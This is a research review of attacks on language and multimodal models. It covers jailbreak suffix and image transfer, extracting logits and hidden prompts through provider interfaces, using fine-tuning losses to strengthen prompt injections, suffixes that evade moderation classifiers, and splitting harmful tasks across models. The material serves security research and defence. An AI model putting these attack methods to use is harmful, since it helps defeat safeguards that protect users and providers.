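Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, later retitled *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, repeated the attack on a wider range of targets. They used the three sets of surrogates from the 2023 work, made three suffixes on each set, and tested them on 13 open models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. They measured how much each suffix increased harmful replies, because some models comply with a few harmful requests even without one. They used a judge model, Llama-Guard, to assess the replies.

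The suffixes transferred to some models, such as MPT-7B-Chat, but the average increase was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B. Those three had been through preference optimisation, a kind of safety training in which the model learns from comparisons between better and worse replies. The vulnerable models had only learned to imitate examples of good replies. OpenChat-3.5-7B also resisted, although it hadn't been through preference optimisation.

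Meade and colleagues trained the base version of Llama2-7B, which had no safety training, to imitate the replies of Llama2-7B-Chat. On five sets of harmful requests without any suffix, the imitation gave harmful replies only 0.2% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. But suffixes optimised directly on the imitation reached high success rates within the first few steps, while the original was much slower and harder to attack. The two models share an architecture and a base model, so the difference probably comes from the safety training. A low rate of harmful replies in ordinary tests is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist an optimised suffix.

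Meade and colleagues tried nine sets of surrogates with the stronger safety training and found no consistent transfer, not even between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama2. The attack often failed on the surrogate itself. For example, suffixes made on Llama2-13B-Chat raised that model's rate of harmful replies by an average of only 4 percentage points. These cases are better evidence about how hard it is to make a working suffix than about whether one would transfer.

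The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4, and they warn that developers may have patched closed models in the meantime. They don't rule out transferable suffixes. They dispute that an attacker can reliably make one and expect it to work on most models, and their evidence is strong.

Newer closed models seem harder to fool with text. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) reports that its own attack had success rates of up to 46.67% on GPT-4.1 but only 18.67% on GPT-5. Every earlier attack in the comparison scored 0% on GPT-5.

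### What predicts whether a jailbreak will transfer?

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested whether the same jailbreak prompts work on models with similar internal representations. A representation is the list of numbers that a model computes for a text partway through its layers. These lists may differ in length and meaning between models, so they compared which prompts had similar representations within each model. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 other prompts with the closest representations in each model, called its neighbours. The similarity score is the number of neighbours the two models have in common divided by the number found in either model, averaged over the prompts. If the models share 60 of their 100 neighbours for every prompt, the score is 60/140, or 0.43.

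The researchers then ran 10,329 known jailbreak prompts on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with ten replies to each prompt. For each pair of models, they measured transfer by how well a prompt's average score on one predicted whether it would succeed on the other. Transfer was always strong between highly similar models and sometimes strong between dissimilar ones, so low similarity does not guarantee safety. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

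A correlation like this could have other causes, such as similar safety training within a family, so Angell and colleagues increased the similarity themselves by training a student model on a teacher's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions. They sent the teacher no harmful ones. In the pair with the largest gain, the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42, meaning the models shared about 59 of 100 neighbours instead of 44. After training, attacks transferred better from student to teacher in all three pairs they tried.

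The researchers measured this improvement in two ways. First, they used the fixed collection of prompts and averaged the teacher's results over those that worked well on the student. The prompts and the teacher stayed the same, so the average could rise only because a different selection of prompts now worked well on the student. This shows that the student had become a better guide to the teacher's weaknesses. Second, they made new suffixes on the student before and after training, and the later ones worked better on the teacher. This test is much closer to a real attack, which would be hard to detect because the attacker's only queries before the attack are harmless.

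Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for an explanation inside the models. Earlier work by Arditi and colleagues had found a refusal direction, the difference between a model's average representation of harmful prompts and its average representation of harmless ones. Adding this direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it reduces refusals of harmful ones. If v is the refusal direction and h(·) is the model's representation of a text, a suffix s pushes a request r away from refusal by

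h(r) · v − h(r + s) · v

where r + s is the request followed by the suffix.

Ball and colleagues made 10,000 suffixes on each of four small open models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests. Suffixes that pushed the model's activations further away from the refusal direction were more likely to work on other requests and other models. Requests that were less aligned with that direction to begin with were easier to get through. Movement at right angles to the refusal direction mattered less, and its effect varied between models. Similarity in meaning between two requests explained at most 4.8% of the variation in success. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

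In their tests, suffixes made on the more resistant Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama 3.2. Qwen may just be a weak target, since it was also the easiest of the four models to fool with its own suffixes. The result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that resistant models are better surrogates, which would be hard to reconcile with the results of Meade and colleagues.

Neither study tested its attacks on a closed model. The largest model in either study had 70 billion parameters, and all the models tested are now at least a generation old. Similarity plausibly helps attacks transfer to current closed models, but an attacker can't calculate the similarity score without seeing those models' representations.

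Transfer may also help defenders. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) examines whether a prompt made to fool a large model also affects small ones, which could serve as an early warning. In one example, a prompt got unsafe replies from both a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and OPT-125m, which has 125 million. This is weak evidence, because OPT-125m was never trained to refuse.

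### Images that cause a wrong description

Many multimodal language models pass a picture through a vision encoder such as CLIP's, and a small network called a connector converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can process alongside text. An attacker can make the model describe a dog as a cat just by changing the encoder's output.

Attacks with this goal transfer well. Liu and colleagues' attack on GPT-4o, which used CLIP encoders as surrogates, had this goal, and *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) claims a success rate of over 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. More recent models are still vulnerable. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) altered pictures so that a model would describe each one as a different, chosen picture. On 1,000 pairs of pictures,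 its average success rate against three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash was 66.7%, compared with 45.2% for the best earlier attack.

It is less clear whether newer models resist these attacks better. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports a success rate of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on the later Claude 4.7. By contrast, *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found that small versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 were more robust than small versions of GPT-4.1. Its test altered both pictures and captions and asked the model whether they matched.

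All these rates depend on what counts as a wrong description. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) includes a strict test that counts an attack as successful only if the similarity between the model's response and the chosen content is at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its best attack passed this test only 3.3% to 15.0% of the time, depending on the closed model. On Claude Opus 4.6, the average similarity was 0.61, but only 12.1% of the pictures reached 0.9. The attack often moves the description closer to the chosen picture without fully replacing the original description. In the GPT-5.6 study, the success rate was 66.7% and the average similarity was 54.2%. If both figures use the same similarity score, the threshold for success was at most about 0.81.

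### Images meant to defeat refusals

An image can also jailbreak a model by making it comply with a harmful request in the accompanying text. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tried to make such images transfer between more than 40 open models. With full access to the surrogates, they optimised each image to raise the probability of harmful replies to many different requests.

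The adversarial images always worked on the models they were made on, usually within 500 steps, but almost never on any others. They did no better when the target model shared a vision encoder or language model with the surrogate. An image made on eight models at once worked on all eight and took no longer to make than an image for one, but it still failed on every model outside the group.

Attacks transferred only to near-copies of a surrogate. When the researchers started from identical components and trained some copies on additional data, an image made on the first model raised the others' harmfulness scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the first model. Further training also weakened the effect. After three passes through the training data instead of one, the same model scored about 40%, not far above the 30% or so it scored without an attack. Images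 made on an ensemble of eight near-copies transferred strongly, except to a model whose connector had first been trained separately.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that an image gives the attacker too much freedom. A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 has about 10¹⁰⁴ possible versions, while a 512 by 512 colour picture has about 10 to the power of 1.9 million. The search can therefore easily find an image that fools all eight surrogates by exploiting only their peculiarities. This would explain why a larger ensemble took no longer to fool. But it can't be the whole explanation, because attacks on image classifiers transfer even though a 224 by 224 picture can change in about 10 to the power of 185,000 ways under a budget of 8/255.

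*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) also attributes poor transfer to overfitting to the surrogate, and claims that a better optimisation method produces image jailbreaks that transfer.

### Why the goal and the encoder might matter

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) propose in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that attacks on a model's input can transfer to other models, while attacks on its internal representations usually can't. In their simplest case, one network computes f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is the representation of x and w is a list of weights. A second network uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. The matrices cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, and any change to x changes both outputs equally.

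Now suppose the attacker adds a change δ directly to the representation. The first network's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ. If Q is a random rotation, the best δ for the first network has its effect on the second multiplied by the cosine of the angle between two random directions. With 4,096 dimensions, that cosine is typically about 1/64 in size, and it has the wrong sign half the time.

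Experiments on real models mostly support this. Soft prompts, which are lists of numbers fed into a language model in place of tokens, worked on the model they were made for but almost never on others of the same width. Text suffixes made using two vision-language models succeeded on 0% to 100% of requests when tried on 14 others. They seemed to work best on models with the same language component.

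Gupta and colleagues explain the failed image jailbreaks by arguing that text is the real input of a vision-language model and that an image acts more like a change to the model's representations. This is the weakest step in their argument, because all these models take pixels as input, just as they take words. In the simple case above, a change to the pixels would transfer perfectly. The argument also has to account for the wrong-description attacks, which use pixels and do transfer.

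Differences in the attackers' goals may explain the conflicting results. Encoders trained to match pictures with captions all had to learn to recognise cats, so they probably rely on some of the same patterns, as the features account of Ilyas and colleagues would predict. A perturbation that contains these patterns changes the encoder's output, which the language model then describes as usual. No ordinary photograph means "comply with this request", so training gives the encoders no common pattern for an attacker to imitate. To make the model comply, the image has to steer the language model through its connector, and the numbers that do this in one model may have a different effect in another. This fits the findings that a shared encoder was not enough for transfer in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments, and that a separately trained connector blocked it completely.

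The explanation is partly a guess, because developers of closed models don't disclose their encoders. The two groups of studies also differ in more than their goal, since a wrong-description attack fits one image to one chosen picture, while Schaeffer and colleagues wanted a single image to work for many requests. Harmfulness may not be the important difference. Schaeffer and colleagues mention that Bailey and colleagues had earlier tried to control models with non-jailbreak images made using an ensemble of two models, and those images didn't transfer either.

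## What does a language model's interface reveal to an attacker?

So far, attackers of closed language models have finished their adversarial suffixes and images on open models before trying them on the target. They can also use the target's answers to guide the search, as query attacks on image classifiers do. How well this works depends on what the developer's interface returns.

At every step, a language model computes a logit for each token in its vocabulary, turns the logits into probabilities and picks the next token. The logarithm of a token's probability, its log-probability, is close to 0 for a token that is almost certain and more negative for less likely ones. From the most to the least informative, an interface may return:

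1. the log-probability of every token in the vocabulary (or all the logits);
2. the log-probabilities of a few of the most likely tokens;
3. only the text of the reply;
4. only whether the service accepted or refused the input.

*Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of the first three. Cohere and GooseAI returned all the log-probabilities, OpenAI returned the top 20, and some other providers returned none. *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's interface for its Claude models returned only text.

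In Fenaux and Kerschbaum's terms, each kind of answer roughly dominates the next. However, an attacker who can send many queries and change the settings between them can often work out what an interface that reveals more would have returned.

### How two harmless features combine

Some interfaces accept a logit bias, a number that the customer adds to a token's logit before the model picks a token. A customer might use it to suppress a swear word. Some interfaces also return the log-probability of the token the model picked. An attacker can combine the two features to learn the log-probabilities of tokens that the model would not otherwise have picked.

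Suppose the most likely next token is "yes", with a log-probability of −0.2 (a probability of 82%). The attacker increases the bias on "perhaps" until it overtakes "yes", which happens at 5.3. This bias equals the gap between the two tokens' log-probabilities, so the log-probability of "perhaps" is −0.2 − 5.3 = −5.5, a probability of about 0.4%. If the attacker knows that the gap is between 0 and 20, each query can halve the range, and eleven queries narrow it to 20/2¹¹, just under 0.01.

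*Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses this bisection, and its algorithm correctly returns minus the bias as the token's logit relative to the top one. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) describes the same method, but its formula adds the bias to the top log-probability instead of subtracting it. In the example, this would give +5.1, which is impossible because a log-probability can't be positive.

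The interface doesn't even have to return the top token's log-probability. Let βᵢ be the bias at which token i overtakes the top token, with β = 0 for the top token itself. The probabilities must add up to 1, so

log pᵢ = −βᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(−βⱼ)

An attacker can learn the whole distribution from an interface that returns only text if the interface accepts biases and always picks the most likely token. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 11 queries for each, the attacker needs 352,000 queries to learn the distribution at a single position in the text.

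An attacker can work out a model's full output from the log-probabilities of only some tokens, because the tokens' logits depend on each other. The model computes its logits by multiplying a list of D internal numbers by a fixed matrix, and D is much smaller than the vocabulary. Once the attacker has learned how the logits depend on each other, about D of them determine the rest. Nazir and colleagues estimate that this cuts the log-probabilities needed for GPT-3.5 Turbo from 100,277 to about 4,600. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) used the same dependence to estimate that D, which OpenAI had not published, is about 4,096. Their queries cost less than $1,000.

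### Recovering hidden prompts

Log-probabilities can also reveal text that the attacker isn't supposed to see. Companies that build products on a language model often put their own instructions before the user's message. Morris and colleagues trained a second model to reconstruct such hidden prompts from next-token probabilities. Given the full distribution from Llama-2 7B, their model recovered 27% of test prompts exactly.

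Nazir and colleagues used the probabilities at several successive positions in the reply, because a model may not use some parts of its prompt until later. On the chat version of the same model, they exactly recovered 51% of test prompts that resembled the training data, compared with 23% for the best earlier method. On two other collections, they recovered 60% of requests for code but only 13% of more varied requests to an assistant.

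Returning fewer logits may not make an interface much safer. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) reports that knowing 0.2% of the logits was almost as good as knowing all of them for recovering an input, and that recovery was sometimes possible without any logits.

### How providers changed their interfaces

OpenAI's interface once returned log-probabilities for text that the customer supplied, so an attacker could directly measure how likely the model was to give any chosen reply. OpenAI removed this feature around September 2023. Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, rebuilt it from what remained. The interface still returned the five highest log-probabilities, and a bias could lift any token into the top five. If the token has probability q after a bias of b, its original probability is

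p = q / ( eᵇ (1 − q) + q )

In the example, a bias of 5.3 raises the probability of "perhaps" from 0.4% to about 45%. The formula then recovers the original 0.4% from the biased probability, so one query replaces eleven.

In March 2024, OpenAI stopped biases from affecting which log-probabilities the interface returned. Bisection could still recover the information that May, but it made the attack much more expensive.

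Interfaces that accept biases but return only the chosen token remain a concern in late 2026. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) shows that they can reveal more than all the log-probabilities do. In exact arithmetic, adding the same number to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor which token wins, so an attacker can learn only the differences between logits. On a computer, the winner can also depend on the logits' actual values, because sums are rounded and the gaps between storable numbers double at every power of two. Standard 32-bit numbers are 2⁻¹⁹ apart just below 32 and 2⁻¹⁸ apart just above it. Suppose two tokens have logits of 30 and 28, and the attacker adds 2 to the first and very slightly more than 4 to the second. Both sums round to exactly 32, and the first token may win the tie. If the logits are instead 29.875 and 27.875,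 their difference is the same, but the sums fall just below 32. The spacing there is fine enough to keep the second sum slightly larger, so the second token wins.

Under stated assumptions, at most 52 queries recover two logits exactly. Chen and Gong extended the method and tested it on a small open model in three widely used serving programs, where it succeeded on all 128 inputs in each. The method requires the logits to stay exactly the same between queries, which may not be true of a commercial service. Hayase and colleagues measured the loss for an eight-token reply 1,000 times on a GPT-3.5 model and found a standard deviation of 0.068, more than 30,000 times the spacing of 2⁻¹⁹.

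The leak is also more useful for copying a model than for fooling it. Chen and Gong used the recovered logits to reconstruct the last layer of a small model, up to a change of coordinates, but the absolute size of the logits does not affect which reply a model gives. They propose subtracting the largest logit from all the others before adding any bias, which eliminated every difference they had observed in controlled tests.

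### A local model proposes and the remote model scores

An attacker who can see log-probabilities can compute the loss for any desired reply, so they have a score oracle. Testing every possible change to the prompt on the target would take too many queries, so Hayase and colleagues used a local model to filter the changes first. The attacker takes the best prompt found so far and makes thousands of copies, each with one token changed. The local model computes the loss for each copy, and the attacker sends only those with the lowest loss to the target, then uses the target's scores to decide which prompts to keep. In the main experiment, the local model ranked 8,192 copies for every 32 sent to the target.

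The attacker wanted a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to produce 574 harmful strings word for word. Like a targeted attack on an image classifier, this is much harder than getting any compliant reply. The local model, Mistral 7B, had no safety training, so prompts made on it alone would have been unlikely to transfer. It could still rank candidate prompts, because ranking doesn't require a surrogate to share the target's tendency to refuse. The attack produced 79.6% of the strings for at most 10 cents each and 86.0% for at most 20 cents each.

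These rates depend heavily on the starting prompt, which already contained the desired string. The model repeated the string before any search in 28% of cases, and only two of 20 attacks succeeded with random starting prompts. The experiment shows that an attacker could control the model's exact words, but it is weak evidence that the model would have supplied harmful information the attacker didn't already have.

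A test on open models measured how much the target's answers help an attacker. Prompts developed using only the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model never got the 7-billion-parameter version to produce the exact string. When the smaller model also scored the candidate prompts, the success rate was 38.8%. This test allowed nearly 400 times as many queries as the one on GPT-3.5, so the two success rates aren't comparable.

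Hayase and colleagues also attacked without a local model. On Vicuna 7B, this version did about 30% better than the original white-box attack for the same number of loss measurements, despite using no gradients. Part of the gain came from choosing more efficiently which token to change, but the result also fits the earlier observation that a gradient poorly predicts the effect of replacing a token.

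The same version worked well on OpenAI's moderation service, a classifier that returned a score for each category of harmful text. After 2,000 requests, the researchers had a single suffix that got 99.2% of 554 new harmful strings past the classifier. About a third of the full set had passed without a suffix. Each request could contain 32 texts, so the search used up to 64,000 queries, which were free at the time.

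### The fine-tuning interface as a score oracle

Withholding log-probabilities from the chat interface doesn't protect a model if another interface returns them in a different form. Many developers let customers fine-tune a closed model, or train it further, on their own examples. The customer uploads pairs of inputs and desired outputs, and the service reports the training loss at each step. The loss measures how unlikely the desired output is under the model, which is what an attacker wants to know. If the learning rate is close to zero, training hardly changes the model, so the reported losses describe the original.

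Labunets and colleagues tested this on two of Google's Gemini models. Their measurements suggested that

reported loss ≈ K(x) + loss of the desired output

where K(x) depends only on the input x. An attacker compares different inputs, so changes in K(x) act as noise. For long outputs the second term is much larger and the noise matters little. For short ones, the reported loss often missed the best candidate but still picked better ones than chance. The service also returned the losses in a shuffled order, but it used the same shuffle for every set of a given size, and the researchers could mostly reconstruct it.

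They used the losses for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page so that a model reading it follows them instead of the user's. They took 40 hand-written injections from a public benchmark and searched for text to add around each one so that it would work more often. As a control, they ran the same search with random numbers in place of the losses.

| Attack | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
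|---|---|---|
| Original injection | 27.5% | 42.5% |
| Search guided by random numbers | 43.8% | 61.3% |
| Search guided by reported losses | 65.3% | 82.0% |

Real losses account for only a little more than half of the improvement on either model. The rest came from trying many variants and keeping the best. For each injection, Labunets and colleagues report the highest success rate in any round of the search. They calculated each rate from 20 replies, so some of the improvement in both searches is probably luck. The comparison between the searches is more reliable because both had the same number of rounds, and it shows that the losses gave the attacker useful information.

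The attack was cheap but slow. Each injection required 90 fine-tuning requests, which took about 15 hours on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours on Gemini 1.5 Flash. These requests were free, and the other queries cost less than $10 in total for all the attacks. Injections made on 1.5 Flash succeeded more than 80% of the time on the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash, but so did those from the random search.

Labunets and colleagues told Google about the problem in November 2024. In April 2025, Google disallowed very small learning rates and required the service to process at least four examples at a time, so that customers could no longer match a loss to a single input. These limits also remove control that ordinary customers may want. Labunets and colleagues add that some other companies' settings did not rule out the same attack.

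### Training an attacker on the target's confidence

An attacker can also use scores to train a model that proposes changes to a text. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with reinforcement learning, which doesn't need the target's gradients. The attacking model replaces a few tokens and is rewarded according to how much the target's confidence in the correct answer falls.

The attack targeted classifiers for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On SNLI, a standard dataset, it reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2.03% after an average of 13 queries per text. On two sections of a second dataset, MNLI, accuracy fell below 1% with 15 or 16 queries.

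These figures are less impressive than they look. The classifiers were based on BERT, a small language model from 2018, and they returned confidences, which many current interfaces don't. The query counts also leave out the queries used to train the attacker. An untrained version of the attacker reduced accuracy on SNLI to 5.73% with 18 queries, so most of the drop came from the search and the classifier's fragility. Several earlier attacks that used only labels reduced it further, to 1.30%, but used 1,000 queries each.

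For attacks on chat models, Chen and colleagues trained the attacker on Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, instead of on the target. Llama Guard also judged the replies, and rated only 11.5% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's as safe, compared with 42.0% for OpenAI's moderation service. The judge errors discussed earlier may partly explain the gap. The newer GPT-5.4-mini was much harder to attack. Llama Guard rated 92.6% of its replies as safe, and the moderation service 84.0%. The researchers did not try the most advanced closed models, because their providers automatically ban accounts that send such prompts.

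### A text-only model as a comparison oracle

An attacker can still get information about a model's confidence when the model returns only text, by asking for it. Zhang and colleagues first asked a vision-language model to rate from 1 to 100 how confident it was that a picture contained a dog. This failed because the model nearly always answered 0, 5 or 95, and a slightly altered picture got the same number. They then showed it two pictures and asked whether the second was less likely to contain a dog. Its answers agreed fairly well with the underlying logits, which the researchers could check because the model was open.

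The model has thus become a comparison oracle. If s(x) is its confidence that picture x contains a dog, the oracle returns

C(x, x′) = 1 if s(x′) < s(x), and 0 otherwise

A random search such as Square Attack needs only one bit of this kind, which, unlike a label, can show progress before the picture reaches a decision boundary. Mistakes do limited harm, since wrongly rejecting a good change only slows the search. The question also looks harmless, so the model is unlikely to refuse it.

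The experiment used 57 ImageNet photographs that all ten target models recognised, with up to 1,000 queries each. An attack succeeded if the model's answer was that the picture did not contain the original object. The researchers compared this search with a transfer attack that used three CLIP encoders as surrogates, and with a search that started from the transfer attack's picture.

| Target | Comparisons only | Transfer only | Transfer, then comparisons |
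|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 50.8% | 92.9% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 35.1% | 71.9% | 80.7% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.6% | 35.1% | 59.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 14.0% | 49.1% | 56.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.3% | 31.6% | 64.9% |

Transfer alone beat comparisons alone on every model, including the five open models not shown here, except Claude Haiku 3.5. Comparisons were most useful as a second step, as queries are in hybrid attacks on image classifiers. Claude Opus 4 was fooled on 15 photographs by comparisons alone, 18 by transfer alone, and 37 by the combined attack, so at least four of those 37 had resisted both methods when used separately.

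The perturbation budget was ε = 32/255, which lets each pixel value change by up to about an eighth of its range. This is four times the 8/255 used in many of the earlier experiments, so these rates would probably be lower under a stricter limit.

Zhang and colleagues also claim that more capable models are easier to attack in this way because they compare pictures more accurately. Among the Qwen models, success with comparisons alone rose with size, from 5.3% to 21.0% and 47.4%. The smallest always chose the first picture, even when the researchers swapped the order, so its answers contained no information. But results for the two Llama models differed by only one photograph, and Claude Opus 4 was harder to fool than the smaller and older Claude Haiku 3.5. A model has to be good enough to make the comparison, but these results don't show that further improvements make it more vulnerable.

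### Acceptance or refusal only

A service that reports only whether it accepted an input gives an attacker one bit of information. Unlike a comparison, that bit doesn't show whether a rejected attempt came close. Layered safeguards are weaker when an attacker can tell from a refusal which layer blocked the input. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that one-bit feedback was enough for successful attacks on deployed safety classifiers.

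## Can several safeguarded models be combined for misuse?

In misuse by combination, a person assembles a forbidden result from parts that different models supplied. Unlike the attacks described so far, this doesn't require making any model go wrong. The model that did the difficult part may have behaved exactly as its developer intended on every request.

In 2023, Glukhov and colleagues argued that refusals can't guarantee the safety of even a single model, because some harmful tasks consist entirely of harmless parts. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) added a second model that would do the harmful parts, and measured how much the two models achieved together.

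### A capable model that refuses and a weak one that complies

In this threat model, the attacker has a set of models M. At turn n, the attacker looks at all earlier prompts and outputs, picks a model mₙ from M and a prompt xₙ, and receives the output oₙ = mₙ(xₙ). The yes-or-no test r equals 1 if an output is what the attacker wanted. The attacker wins as soon as r(oₙ) = 1 and loses after N unsuccessful turns. If M contains only copies of one model, this is ordinary misuse of that model.

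The experiments paired a highly capable model that refused harmful requests with a less capable one that usually complied. In Fenaux and Kerschbaum's terms, neither source dominates the other. Many harmful tasks have a part that is difficult but harmless and a part that is easy but harmful, so the attacker can send each part to the model that will do it.

The word "safe" in the paper's title therefore has two meanings. The capable model is safe because it refuses harmful requests, and the weak one because it carries them out badly. The weak model produces the final harmful output, and its log would show this, but an attacker can run an open model on their own computer, where nobody else sees the log. The capable model's provider receives only harmless requests.

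Models that comply with harmful requests are easy to find. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that safeguards are much easier to remove from open models than from closed ones, and according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Open models are also weak only relative to the leading closed ones, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the most advanced open models only several months behind.

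Jones and colleagues assume the attacker can't do the work unaided, since neither model would help an expert who could. They mainly have in mind an attacker who wants to automate a task and must choose one strategy in advance.

### Who divides the task?

In manual decomposition, a person decides which model handles each part of the task, and the same plan works for every task of that type. The capable model produces a harmless version of the result, and the weak model alters it.

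When there is no obvious way to split a task, an attacker can use automated decomposition, which doesn't require them to understand how the task breaks down. A weak model proposes harmless tasks that resemble the harmful one, a capable model solves them, and the weak model uses the solutions when it attempts the original task.

Jones and colleagues tested manual decomposition on 300 requests for programs with a deliberate security flaw and 300 requests for explicit images of adults. They tested automated decomposition on 130 requests for hacking scripts and on writing tweets that would lower simulated users' opinion of a politician. They compared each combination of models with a single model that received the whole task in one request, and with a single model that did all the parts of the divided task. The second comparison separates the benefit of dividing the work from that of adding a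 second model.

### Results from 2024

The capable model in the last column is DALL-E 3 for the images and Claude 3 Opus for everything else.

| Task | Weak model | Alone, whole task | Alone, divided task | With the capable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed programs | Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Flawed programs | Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Flawed programs | Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
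| Flawed programs | Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |
| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B | 10.8% | 8.5% | 21.5% |
| Explicit images, unrealistic settings | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 30.0% |

Claude 3 Opus alone never produced a flawed program, because it refused every time. Llama 2 70B's results are the clearest evidence that the second model matters. It refused only 3% of the time when working from its own program, but rarely succeeded. Starting from Claude's program instead raised its success rate to 42.7%, with a refusal rate of 1.7%. Since the refusal rate hardly changed, the better starting program must account for nearly all of the gain.

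This pair also shows the largest gain. Mixtral gained only six percentage points on the same task. Llama 2 13B refused more than 80% of the time even when it had Claude's program, so it hardly counts as the compliant model. On the hacking scripts, the doubled success rate means 14 more scripts out of 130.

Jones and colleagues predict that the risk will grow as both kinds of model improve, but their data only partly support this. Claude 3 Opus was usually the best partner, but with Llama 2 70B it did just 3.7 points better than Haiku, the smallest Claude 3 model. Mistral 7B did much better on flawed programs than the larger Mixtral.

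GPT-4 judged whether the programs and scripts worked. Some of the researchers found the code hard to assess, and the team didn't have security experts check it. As with other judge models, GPT-4's errors could inflate the success rates. A useful control would be to have it judge Claude's unaltered programs, since ordinary code sometimes contains security flaws by accident. The image results are more reliable because the researchers labelled the pictures themselves, in shuffled order and without knowing which method had produced them. The tweet experiment is the least informative because GPT-4 played all of the users. In that experiment, combining models improved success by 5 points for single users and 33 for pairs of users.

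The single-model baselines were also weak. The requests for programs and scripts openly stated their malicious purpose, which makes a refusal more likely, and the researchers made little effort to get around refusals. They acknowledge that a stronger jailbreak might have outperformed the combined models on some tasks.

### Questions that neither model answers alone

A test of combined misuse should use tasks that are too hard for a weak model and that a capable model refuses. If the capable model will do the whole task, the attacker doesn't need a second one. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025; first released as *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*) reports that the example tasks published by Jones and colleagues don't meet this requirement, because newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o don't refuse them.

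Brown and colleagues define misuse uplift on a set of tasks T as

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

where r_attack is the share of tasks that the attacker completes with the capable model's help and r_weak is the share that the weak model completes alone. They built their questions in four steps:

1. GPT-4.1 rewrote multiple-choice questions from WMDP, an existing test of hazardous knowledge, to make them more harmful.
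2. Three capable models answered each new question, and the researchers kept it only if all three agreed.
3. They discarded questions that safety-trained Claude models were willing to answer.
4. They discarded questions that weak models could answer, keeping those that the models got wrong in at least four of five runs.

Only 50 biology questions passed every filter. The number of initial candidates is 4,800 in the main text but about 7,500 in the appendix, so the pass rate was roughly one in 100 or one in 150. The researchers also made a set of cybersecurity questions, and they restrict access to the benchmark.

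Brown and colleagues then compared decomposition with four published jailbreak methods on the biology questions. Each attack could query the capable model up to twelve times per question. The weak model was Qwen2.5-7B, which they had trained to divide questions better for the results in the last column.

| Capable model | Direct question | Best jailbreak | Decomposition | Improved decomposition |
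|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 41.6% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 52.8% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 52.0% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 45.3% | 50.6% |

Decomposition had its largest advantage on GPT-5, which resisted jailbreaks best. GPT-5 answered about 1% of the original questions but 48.3% of the partial ones. On models that refused less, jailbreaks often did as well or better. Brown and colleagues claim that decomposition also did best on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but one jailbreak scored slightly higher in their results.

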